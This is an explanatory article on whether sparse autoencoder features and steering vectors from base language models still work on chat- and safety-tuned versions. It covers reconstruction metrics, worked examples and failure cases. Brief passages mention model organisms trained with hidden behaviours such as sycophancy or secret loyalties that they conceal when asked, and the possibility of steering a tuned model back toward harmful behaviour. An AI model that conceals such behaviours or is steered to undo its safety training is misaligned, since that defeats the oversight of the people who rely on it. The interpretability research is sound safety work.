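# Do sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors from a base model still work after chat and safety training?

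## Base models, tuned models and the tools that are moved between them

A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal state into parts that people can often name. A steering vector pushes that state in a chosen direction to change what the model writes. Researchers build each tool from one version of a model, but most language models exist in several versions. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further into an assistant that holds conversations and refuses harmful requests. Other people may then train that assistant again for their own purposes.

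Whether a tool from one version still works on another matters partly because some of these tools take a lot of compute to build. It also matters for safety, because if tools from before safety training still work after it, the training may have left the model's harmful concepts in place and changed only when the model uses them.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers create a base model by training a network on a very large body of text, including books, news articles, code and forum conversations. They adjust its weights, the numbers that define it, until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant. When a user writes the input as a dialogue between a person and an assistant, the most likely continuation is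 a reply, so the model can answer without any change to its weights.

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It starts from the base model's weights and changes them. The result is a chat model, which many papers call an "instruct" or "IT" model. If the training taught the model to refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful behaviour, it is also a safety-tuned model.

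Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training follows and uses comparisons between answers. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation drops the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

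The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of one such recipe. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained a base model with 7 billion weights on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on 50 billion more to improve its handling of long documents. For the version that reasons step by step before it answers, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.27 million examples. About 90,000 of these, or 4%, came from three collections of safety prompts, and DeepSeek R1, another developer's model, generated the answers. Preference training used 200,000 prompts, about 12,000 of them from the same safety collections. A strong model supplied the preferred answer to each prompt, and a much weaker model supplied the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then used roughly 100,000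 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

Safety data are thus a small part of a short final phase, so safety training may leave most of the base model's internals intact, though even a small share of the data could still change them substantially. The data used in base training and post-training can also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the second stage of base training, so their base model had already trained on the kind of material used in post-training.

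Some tuned models are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it or test whether some method finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as sycophantic deference or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked directly. Other model organisms show emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as insecure code.

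Model organisms are useful because researchers know what flaw they trained into them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that an organism should also keep the general abilities of the model it came from, and that its text and activations should not carry obvious marks of artificial training. This matters for transfer because a tool might fail on a crudely made organism when the training damaged the model, regardless of whether it changed the concept under study. Wang and colleagues call the starting model the "base model" even when it is an instruction-tuned Gemma 2, a chat model from Google. In the stricter sense, a base model has had no post-training.

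### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + \text{output of layer } \ell$$

The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer for a given token is an activation. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding. What a layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

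The direction that represents a concept in this space is not fixed. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models that behave identically could therefore have very different activations, and a tool made for one would not work on the other. Tools may still transfer from a base model to its tuned version because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights, and nothing in post-training rewards rotating the whole stream.

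### Dictionaries of features

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works poorly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out a common explanation called superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them have to overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its two halves as

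$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns an activation $x$ with $n$ entries into a list $f(x)$ of $M$ strengths, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder multiplies each strength by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ holds the sparsity rule, which makes most of the strengths zero. Lieberum and colleagues use a rule called JumpReLU, which keeps a value if it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK, an alternative, keeps only the $K$ largest values. Training then minimises

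$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ counts the strengths that are not zero, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the strengths instead of their number.

A two-dimensional example with three dictionary directions shows how this works. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder measures how far an activation extends along each direction, with no biases and every threshold at 4.5. For the activation $(3, 4)$, it computes 3, 4 and 5. Only the 5 passes the threshold, so the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which reconstructs the activation exactly from one direction. The sum $3d_1 + 4d_2$ is also exact, but it uses two directions, which raises the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$.

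A quarter-turn rotation would take $(3, 4)$ to $(-4, 3)$. The encoder of the same dictionary would then get −4, 3 and 0. None of these passes the threshold, so the reconstruction would be $(0, 0)$, with a squared error of 25.

A feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation strength. Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latent", to distinguish the learned entries from the concepts the model is supposed to represent, since the two may not match. Researchers infer what a feature means from the text that activates it. For example, one feature in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) has the label "Online scams and fraudulent emails" and activates on words such as "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding".

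Training good dictionaries takes a lot of computation. The main release of the first Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, each with between about 16,000 and one million features, and training them took over a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. Lieberum and colleagues trained nearly all of them on base models, which gave researchers studying the chat versions a strong reason to reuse the base-model SAEs. Researchers can now also use Gemma Scope 2, which includes tools for the chat-tuned Gemma 3 models, or train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for two models at once. Base-model SAEs are still more informative for the safety question, because safety training played no part in making them.

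### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. The commonest recipe needs no dictionary. Researchers collect activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, a set $B$ that shows the behaviour they want and a set $A$ that does not, and subtract one average from the other. In the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), the difference-in-means direction and its use are

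$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} a_i, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations at one chosen layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

Suppose two rude replies give the activations $(4, 1)$ and $(6, 3)$, and two polite replies give $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$. The averages are $(5, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $v = (4, -1)$. Adding $v$ to the polite activation $(1, 2)$ gives $(5, 1)$, which lies among the rude ones. Using $\alpha = 0.5$ moves the activation half as far, to $(3, 1.5)$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes towards politeness.

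This example is favourable to the method because the two groups are well separated and the differences within the pairs, $(3, -1)$ and $(5, -1)$, point in almost the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the method with a case like this. When the differences point in scattered directions, their average represents none of them well.

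Moving a steering vector to another model raises a problem of scale, because one model's activations may be much longer vectors than another's, and the same push is then relatively weaker. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, deal with this in their work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as evil or sycophantic. They shrink the vector to length one and multiply it by the average length $\mu$ of the activations in the model they are steering:

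$$x \leftarrow x + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A given $c$ then produces the same relative push in either model. A feature's decoder direction can also serve as a steering vector.

### Three grades of transfer

A tool can "transfer" from a base model to a tuned one in three senses. The first is reconstruction, where a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructs the tuned model's activations with little error. The second is meaning, where a feature activates on the same kind of content in both models. The third is effect, where adding a direction changes the tuned model's behaviour as it changed the base model's. Evidence for one does not automatically count as evidence for another. The idea that safety training leaves harmful concepts in place is mainly about meaning, while the worry that someone could bring the harmful behaviour back is mainly about effect.

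A base model's dictionary can reconstruct a tuned model's activations accurately even when its features have changed meaning. Suppose the base model in the toy case produces the activation $(3, 4)$ on threats, and the tuned model produces $(3, 4)$ on explanations of why threats are wrong. The old dictionary reconstructs both perfectly, with the same feature at the same strength, although the feature now represents something else. This is possible because the reconstruction is computed from the activation alone, without the text that produced it.

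In practice, a subtler failure that reconstruction scores can miss is more likely. These scores are averages over many tokens, so a feature for something rare, such as instructions for poisoning someone, contributes almost nothing to them. That feature could change its meaning entirely, or post-training could create a concept missing from the old dictionary, and the average would barely move. Marks and colleagues raise a related worry that the representations a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns later, in which case researchers would mostly find the ones that survived.

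A feature can also keep its meaning after post-training but lose its effect on the output. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) distinguishes a feature's detection direction, which belongs to the encoder, from its representation direction, which belongs to the decoder. The layers before a feature determine when it activates, and the layers after it determine what adding its direction does. Suppose a later layer in the base model reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and turns a high reading into hostile text. Adding $5d_3 = (3, 4)$ raises the reading by 5. If post-training changes that layer so that it reads along $(0.8, -0.6)$, the same addition raises the reading by $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$. The feature still activates on threats as before, but steering with it does nothing. Safety training would have this result if it cut the link between a concept and the behaviour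 but left the concept unchanged.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues take a persona vector from a checkpoint of the base model's training and test whether it still steers the same trait in the post-trained model. Success in a steering test like this means that the tuned model's later layers still turn that direction into behaviour. But the researcher added the activation, and the tuned model might never produce one like it in ordinary use.

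## Reconstructing a tuned model's activations with a base-model dictionary

Reconstruction is the most direct test of transfer, and researchers have run it on several families of chat models since 2024. In most families, the base model's dictionary does almost as well as one trained on the chat model, but how close it comes depends on which of two common scores is used. For the same dictionary on the same model, the two scores can differ by nearly forty percentage points.

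### Two ways of scoring a reconstruction

The first score comes from splicing. Researchers run the tuned model on some text up to a chosen layer, replace each activation $x$ with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and then run the remaining layers. If the reconstruction lacks something those layers use, the model predicts the text less well. Cross-entropy loss measures prediction quality as the average of $-\ln p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions.

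Researchers usually convert the change in loss into a percentage, called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the dictionary spliced in, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that raises the loss as much as zero ablation scores 0%.

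Take the chat version of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on the base version at layer 16, halfway up the model. The clean loss is 1.70, the loss with the base model's dictionary is 1.80, and the zero-ablation loss is 10.37:

$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} = 98.85\%$$

A dictionary trained on the chat model itself recovers 99.01%, so by this score the base model's dictionary works almost as well on the chat model.

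The second score compares the activations directly, without running the rest of the model:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). A dictionary that always returned the average activation would score zero, and a worse one scores below zero. On the Mistral chat model, the base model's dictionary explains only 60.9% of the variance, against 69.2% for the chat model's own. In terms of FVU, it misses 39.1% where the other misses 30.8%, which is over a quarter more.

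Loss recovered makes both dictionaries look better than they are because it compares them with zero ablation, which stops the model from using the text at all. With its activations set to zero, Mistral-7B gives each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, so its loss is $\ln 32{,}000$, or 10.37. Any reconstruction that leaves the model roughly functional therefore scores near the top of the scale. A dictionary that recovered 95% would still add 0.43 to the loss, which cuts the probability of the correct token by about a third on a typical token. Comparing the added losses directly is more informative. The base model's dictionary adds 0.10, and the chat model's own adds 0.08.

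The effect is stronger on text that the chat model wrote itself. Mistral's chat model has a loss of only 0.16 on replies it generated by always picking the most likely next token. Splicing in the base model's dictionary roughly triples that loss to 0.49, but the loss recovered is still 97.42%.

Explained variance has a different weakness. It counts every difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, including differences that no later layer uses, so a dictionary can get a mediocre score even when its reconstructions leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. The two metrics are not interchangeable, and a claim that a dictionary "transfers" means little unless the reader knows which one it is based on.

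### The first tests on chat models

The first tests, in 2024, covered three pairs of base and chat models: Mistral-7B, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, and the first version of Google's Gemma 2B. Researchers trained one dictionary on each model of a pair, at a middle layer of the residual stream, and tried both dictionaries on both models. The results below are for general text from the Pile, a public training corpus, without chat formatting. They exclude tokens with unusually large activation norms, which made up less than 0.3% of the total.

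| Model | Dictionary from | Active features per token | Added loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B chat | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B chat | base | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B base | base | 95 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B base | chat | 72 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | chat | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
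| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | base | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | base | 22 | 0.36 | 96.58% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | chat | 44 | 0.38 | 96.47% | 69.9% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | chat | 60 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | base | 219 | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

Mistral and Qwen dictionaries reconstructed activations only modestly worse when moved between the base and chat versions, but the first Gemma's did much worse. In Mistral, transfer was weaker from chat to base. On the base model's activations, the chat model's dictionary explained 15.5 points less variance than the base model's own and more than doubled the added loss. In Qwen, the larger drop in explained variance was from base to chat, at 16.9 points compared with 4.5 from chat to base. The Mistral result is odd if one thinks of a chat model as the base model plus something extra, because the chat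 model's dictionary should then cover everything in the base model.

The number of active features may explain part of this. These dictionaries do not fix that number, so it changes when a dictionary is applied to a different model. In both model families, explained variance fell further in the transfer direction where the borrowed dictionary used fewer features than the model's own. A borrowed dictionary that uses more features, as the Mistral base dictionary does on the chat model, can combine more directions to reconstruct each activation, so it scores better than it would at equal sparsity.

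In the two Qwen chat rows, the base model's dictionary explains 17 points less variance than the chat model's own but adds only about half as much loss. On prompts that users would write, splicing in the base model's dictionary even lowered the Qwen chat model's loss, from 4.20 to 3.69, for a "recovery" of 104%. Post-training teaches a chat model to write replies, not to predict what users type, so its loss on prompts is poor even without splicing, and a distorted activation can happen to improve it. Scores on replies are therefore more meaningful. On replies to about 50 instructions, the Mistral base and chat dictionaries explained 49.7% and 54.4% of the variance, respectively. Both explained less variance than on the Pile, and the gap between them was smaller.

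A dictionary transferred between separately trained models can score much worse than this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes five small transformers that share their input embeddings but start from different random seeds. A dictionary trained on one of them gave negative explained variance at every internal point of the others, which means it did worse than always returning the average. The models' activation spaces differ by a rotation nearly as large as a random one. Its distance from no rotation is between 9.4 and 10.7, compared with about 11.3 for a random rotation in that space. Rotations like the quarter-turn in the toy example therefore do occur between separately trained models, but post-training evidently did not rotate the activations of Mistral and Qwen in this way.

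Gemma Scope repeated the test later in 2024 on Gemma 2 9B, a newer model than the Gemma that had failed it. For comparison, it also trained several dictionaries on the chat model, using ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in Gemma's chat format. It then spliced both kinds of dictionary into the chat model and tested them on 1,024 replies the model had written. The base model's dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the chat model's own, but the gap in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was clearly wider. Rescaling the chat model's activations to the average length of the base model's did not help, so a simple change of scale did not cause the gap.

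To explain both results, the developers proposed that fine-tuning mostly does a "re-weighting" of features the base model already has, and also adds some chat-specific features with little influence on the next token. The base-model dictionary cannot reconstruct the new features, which raises FVU, but their absence hardly affects the loss. The data are also consistent with the old directions having shifted slightly and the later layers being robust to the resulting error. Splicing cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it cannot show that a feature with little effect on average is unimportant when it does activate.

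*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety behaviour and language identity mix inside models, cites the 2024 tests as its reason for applying Gemma Scope's base-model dictionaries directly to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It reports that the dictionaries it used on Llama-3.1-8B recover 98.3% of the loss and explain 77.6% of the variance, which is the usual gap between these scores.

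### New text, new model and deeper layers

A chat model differs from its base model in both its weights and the text it handles. A dictionary trained on web pages might therefore do badly on conversations even if the model had never changed. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two effects. They trained dictionaries on six base models with 2 to 9 billion weights, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of general text. They worked at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth.

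They measured FVU in three settings: the base model on general text, the base model on real chat conversations, and the chat model on the same conversations. Switching from general text to conversations raised FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. So more than half of the total 7–8% increase came from the conversations being unlike the dictionary's training text, and the rest came from post-training.

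So if a base-model dictionary does poorly on a chat model's replies, much of the shortfall may have nothing to do with safety training or other post-training, and training the dictionary on some conversations from the base model might remove that part. Galichin and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the chat models with chat data, and the base-model dictionaries did about 9% worse than the chat dictionaries. The chat dictionaries were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the others, so the gap could be larger with equal training.

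Galichin and colleagues then argue that post-training changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift and test with other methods. The Qwen2.5 models were an exception in the reconstruction results because their dictionaries lost very little in any setting. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training data, which would make chat text less different from that data and the chat model less different from the base model.

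Their deepest layer was three quarters of the way up. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested deeper layers in a diffusion language model. This kind of model starts with a text full of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, using the whole text at each step, rather than writing from left to right. They trained matching dictionaries on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27, and inserted both kinds into the tuned version.

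At every layer up to 23, the two dictionaries behaved almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest, the base model's dictionary raised the loss noticeably more, and the difference was much larger when the tuned model was answering instructions. Tuning for a new style of answer plausibly changes the deepest layers most, because they are closest to the choice of the next token.

Wang and colleagues compute explained variance by dividing by $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ without first subtracting the average activation, so a dictionary gets credit for reproducing the average. In the early layers of Dream-7B, splicing in a dictionary could also lower the loss, so a small or negative change in loss there is weak evidence of an accurate reconstruction. The contrast at layer 27 does not depend on either problem, because both dictionaries went through the same test.

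There is a similar hint from an ordinary language model. In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen Team released dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models, using only the base version for six of them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies the dictionary for the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B to the instruction-tuned version. On 549 questions that the tuned model had refused or answered wrongly, the dictionary explained only 50% of the variance in activations. Some of that shortfall may come from the dictionary itself, since last-layer activations could be hard to reconstruct in the base model too.

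An earlier check for the same study had given a much better figure, 82%, but it mistakenly used activations from four layers further down, where the dictionary was not meant to work. That the dictionary scored well there is a reason to be cautious about good reconstruction scores in general. The researchers ultimately relied on interventions rather than reconstruction. They intervened on the features at the correct layer and changed the model's behaviour in 30 out of 30 cases, so a dictionary that misses half the variance can still contain features with a strong effect.

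### After reinforcement learning

Most of these tests used models tuned for conversation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code might change a model's internals more, since the model learns from its own attempts instead of from example answers. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-1.7B in *SAEPO*. They trained a dictionary on the base model with general web text, froze it, then trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. They fed the model the same worked solutions before and after the reinforcement learning, so that any difference came from the change in the model.

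They scored each reconstruction by its cosine similarity to the original activation, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For mathematics, the score fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940, depending on the training algorithm. For code, it fell from 0.952 to between 0.945 and 0.949. Between 94% and 97% of the thousand most frequently active features were still in the top thousand after training.

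The drop for mathematics is larger than it looks. If a reconstruction has the best possible length, it misses a share of the activation's squared length equal to $1 - \cos^2$. The fall in cosine from 0.957 to 0.932 therefore raises the missed share from about 8% to about 13%, an increase of roughly half from a low starting point.

The run was also short, at 250 steps of 32 questions each, or 8,000 questions in all, whereas the Olmo 3 recipe used roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The training objective penalized moving away from the starting model. Zhao and colleagues also used the frozen dictionary's features during training to decide which tokens in an answer deserved credit, which could have encouraged the model to keep using those features. Their result shows that a dictionary can still work after a brief course of reinforcement learning, but it gives little idea of what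 happens over the much longer runs used to train current reasoning models.

### Where transfer fails

The first Gemma 2B is the clearest failure. The base model's dictionary recovered a quarter of the chat model's loss, and its explained variance was −1,499%, meaning that its squared error was about sixteen times the variance of the activations. In the other direction, the chat model's dictionary had 6,928 active features per token on the base model, compared with 39 for the base model's own dictionary. Its reconstructions raised the loss to 98.30, far above the 12.45 from replacing the activations with zeros.

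The researchers compared the weights of the base and chat versions of several models and found an unusually large difference for the first Gemma 2B. A large enough change to the weights could turn or stretch the feature directions, so that the encoder trained on the base model would respond to the wrong things. The comparison covers only a few pairs of models, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Gemma 2 transferred well in both the Gemma Scope tests and those of Galichin and colleagues, so nothing common to the Gemma family prevents transfer.

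Dictionaries also fail on a few tokens in models where they otherwise transfer well. These tokens, mostly the marker that opens every text along with some line breaks, have activations many times longer than the rest, and a dictionary from the other version of the model reconstructs them very badly. They make up 0.22% of tokens in the chat version of Mistral. Including them raises the average squared error of the base model's dictionary from 1,327 to 724,350 and cuts its explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2%, but loss recovered falls only from 98.85% to 98.38%. Explained variance drops further in the small Qwen chat model, from 59.2% to −160.2%.

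Post-training also changes which tokens have these long activations. In the Qwen base model, they are all on the opening marker, but in the chat version, 71% are on other tokens among the first ten.

Researchers now commonly leave such tokens out. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports filtering out extremely long activations while training its dictionaries, and Galichin and colleagues excluded the markers that open and close a text. This is reasonable for general use, but some of the skipped tokens are important. When Gemma Scope's developers trained dictionaries on the chat model, they skipped the tokens that introduce the user's turn because their activations are so long. Studies of refusal often take their measurements at chat-format tokens, where a dictionary may be inaccurate even if it does well on average over ordinary words.

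Further fine-tuning by other people also causes problems. A later test used two models from public collections, a Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics and a first-generation Gemma 2B tuned on Python code. The Mistral model was tuned directly from the base version, but the Gemma model was tuned from the chat version, so it was two rounds of tuning away from the model its dictionary was trained on.

| | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B base | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
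|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Added loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Variance explained | 68% | 58% | 97% | −1,027% |

For Mistral, the added loss barely changed and explained variance fell by ten points, much as it had for the chat version. The dictionary failed for Gemma. In the base model, 48% of its features never activated on the test text, but nearly all of those did in the Python model. They activated only weakly, which suggests that their directions were slightly off rather than that they represented new content.

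The cosine similarity between the original and tuned models' activations on the same tokens would have predicted both results. The researchers measured it before using any dictionary, and it averaged 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. Someone with a new fine-tuned model could run this check in minutes, but two models are too few to show how high the similarity must be to safely reuse a base-model dictionary.

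The researchers also measured how closely each feature's activations correlated between the two models. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. In Gemma, about a tenth of the sampled features still had correlations above 0.8. Some features may therefore remain usable when the dictionary as a whole has failed, although the high correlations could also be noise, given how poor the reconstruction is.

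### Repairing a dictionary

When a dictionary transfers poorly because of a few long activations, researchers can repair it with much less training than a new one would need. In the 2024 tests, they took the Mistral base model's dictionary, which had been trained on 800 million tokens, and trained it further on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens, 0.6% as many. They kept the original learning rate and sparsity penalty but used smaller batches. They again used text from the Pile, but this time they included the long activations.

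Explained variance on the chat model rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of a dictionary trained on the chat model from scratch. The repaired dictionary was also sparser, with 86 active features per token against 101. For Qwen, 2.5 million activations were enough to raise explained variance from −160.2% to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for the chat model's own dictionary. The researchers did not try the repair on the first Gemma 2B, where it would have had far more to correct. They also did not check whether people could still interpret the repaired features.

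Loss recovered is a poor measure of whether this repair worked, because a new dictionary can score well on it after very little training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dictionary for Qwen3-8B recovered 98.4% of the loss when trained on 5 million tokens and 98.9% when trained on 500 million. The repaired Mistral dictionary's 98.75% falls between these figures, though the models differ. The paper also warns that dictionaries that perform equally well when spliced into a model may contain different features. The recovery in explained variance is better evidence that starting from the old dictionary helped.

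Finetuning a base-model dictionary on the tuned model has since become part of normal practice. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes its example dictionaries for the smallest chat-tuned Gemma 3 model as "finetuned" on that model.

A repaired dictionary is probably better for studying a chat model, but the unrepaired one is still more informative for the safety question, because the repair may have moved the dictionary's directions to fit the chat model. Researchers can compare the two versions to see which directions moved.

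### What an average leaves out

Both scores are averages, and a few large directions can dominate them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component. The unusually long activations cause this. Writing $w_1$ for that direction's share of the variance, the total splits into two parts:

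$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{1} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

$\text{FVU}_1$ is the fraction of variance left unexplained along the dominant direction, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is the fraction left unexplained in all other directions. Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other directions together hold only about 0.11% of the variance, but they carry nearly everything that distinguishes one token's content from another's. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries missed 33% of the variance in those directions and still explained 99.96% of the total, because the missed part was less than 0.04% of it.

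This suggests a second explanation for the Qwen2.5 exception that Galichin and colleagues found. If one direction accounts for most of the variance and post-training doesn't change it, FVU will stay low however much the other directions change. Galichin and colleagues excluded opening and closing markers, but in Qwen2.5-7B the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance after Delisle and Tan leave out the first position of each text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same step reduces its share from 97% to 3%. Reporting the error outside the dominant direction would show how much Qwen2.5's low FVU depends on that direction.

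The same arithmetic shows how little a rare concept, such as poisoning someone, affects these scores. Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 100, and the concept appears on one token in 10,000, where it adds a vector of length 5 along its own direction. That is a strong signal on that token, because its squared length is 25, compared with a typical 100 for everything else. But averaged over all tokens, it adds only $25/10{,}000 = 0.0025$ to the variance.

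A dictionary that explains 90% of everything, including this concept, has an FVU of 10%. Now suppose that post-training has moved the concept to a direction the dictionary lacks, so the dictionary misses it completely and works as before on the rest:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{0.10 \times 99.9975 + 0.0025}{100} = 10.002\%$$

The score changes by two thousandths of a percentage point. Splicing the reconstruction into the model and measuring the loss is no better at detecting the missing concept. Even if its absence raised the loss by 3 on the tokens where the concept appears, making the correct token about twenty times less likely, the average loss would rise by only 0.0003, or about 0.003 percentage points of loss recovered on the Mistral scale.

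Measuring FVU only on tokens where the concept appears would reveal the failure. On those tokens, the squared distance from the average is about 125. The dictionary misses 10 of that from the rest of the activation and all 25 from the concept, so FVU is 28% instead of 10%. To run this test, researchers need to know which concept to look for and have enough text containing it.

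## Which features become active after tuning

If a base model's dictionary reconstructs a chat model's activations well, post-training may have barely changed the activations, so that the same features still describe them. It may also have changed them substantially, but in ways that other features in the dictionary can describe. Researchers distinguish these cases by comparing which features are active in each model.

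Galichin and colleagues argue that the chat model often uses different features than the base model, but from the same dictionary. In their account of feature drift, existing features activate in new places or at new strengths, and post-training adds few or no new ones. If they are right, a model learns to refuse harmful requests largely by using concepts the base model already had.

### Tokens where the activations diverge

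Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of their six models on the same 10 million tokens of general web text, so any difference in the activations came from the weights. They kept only the tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (an angle of more than about 26 degrees). In the median model, these made up 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers. On the remaining four fifths or more, the activations may be similar enough for the base model's dictionary to work.

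On the divergent tokens, they computed an explained ratio, which compares the dictionary's error with the distance between the two models:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation, and both squared distances are averages. A ratio below one means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is.

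They also computed an intersection ratio, which compares the sets of active features $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

It is 1 if exactly the same features are active in both models and 0 if they have none in common.

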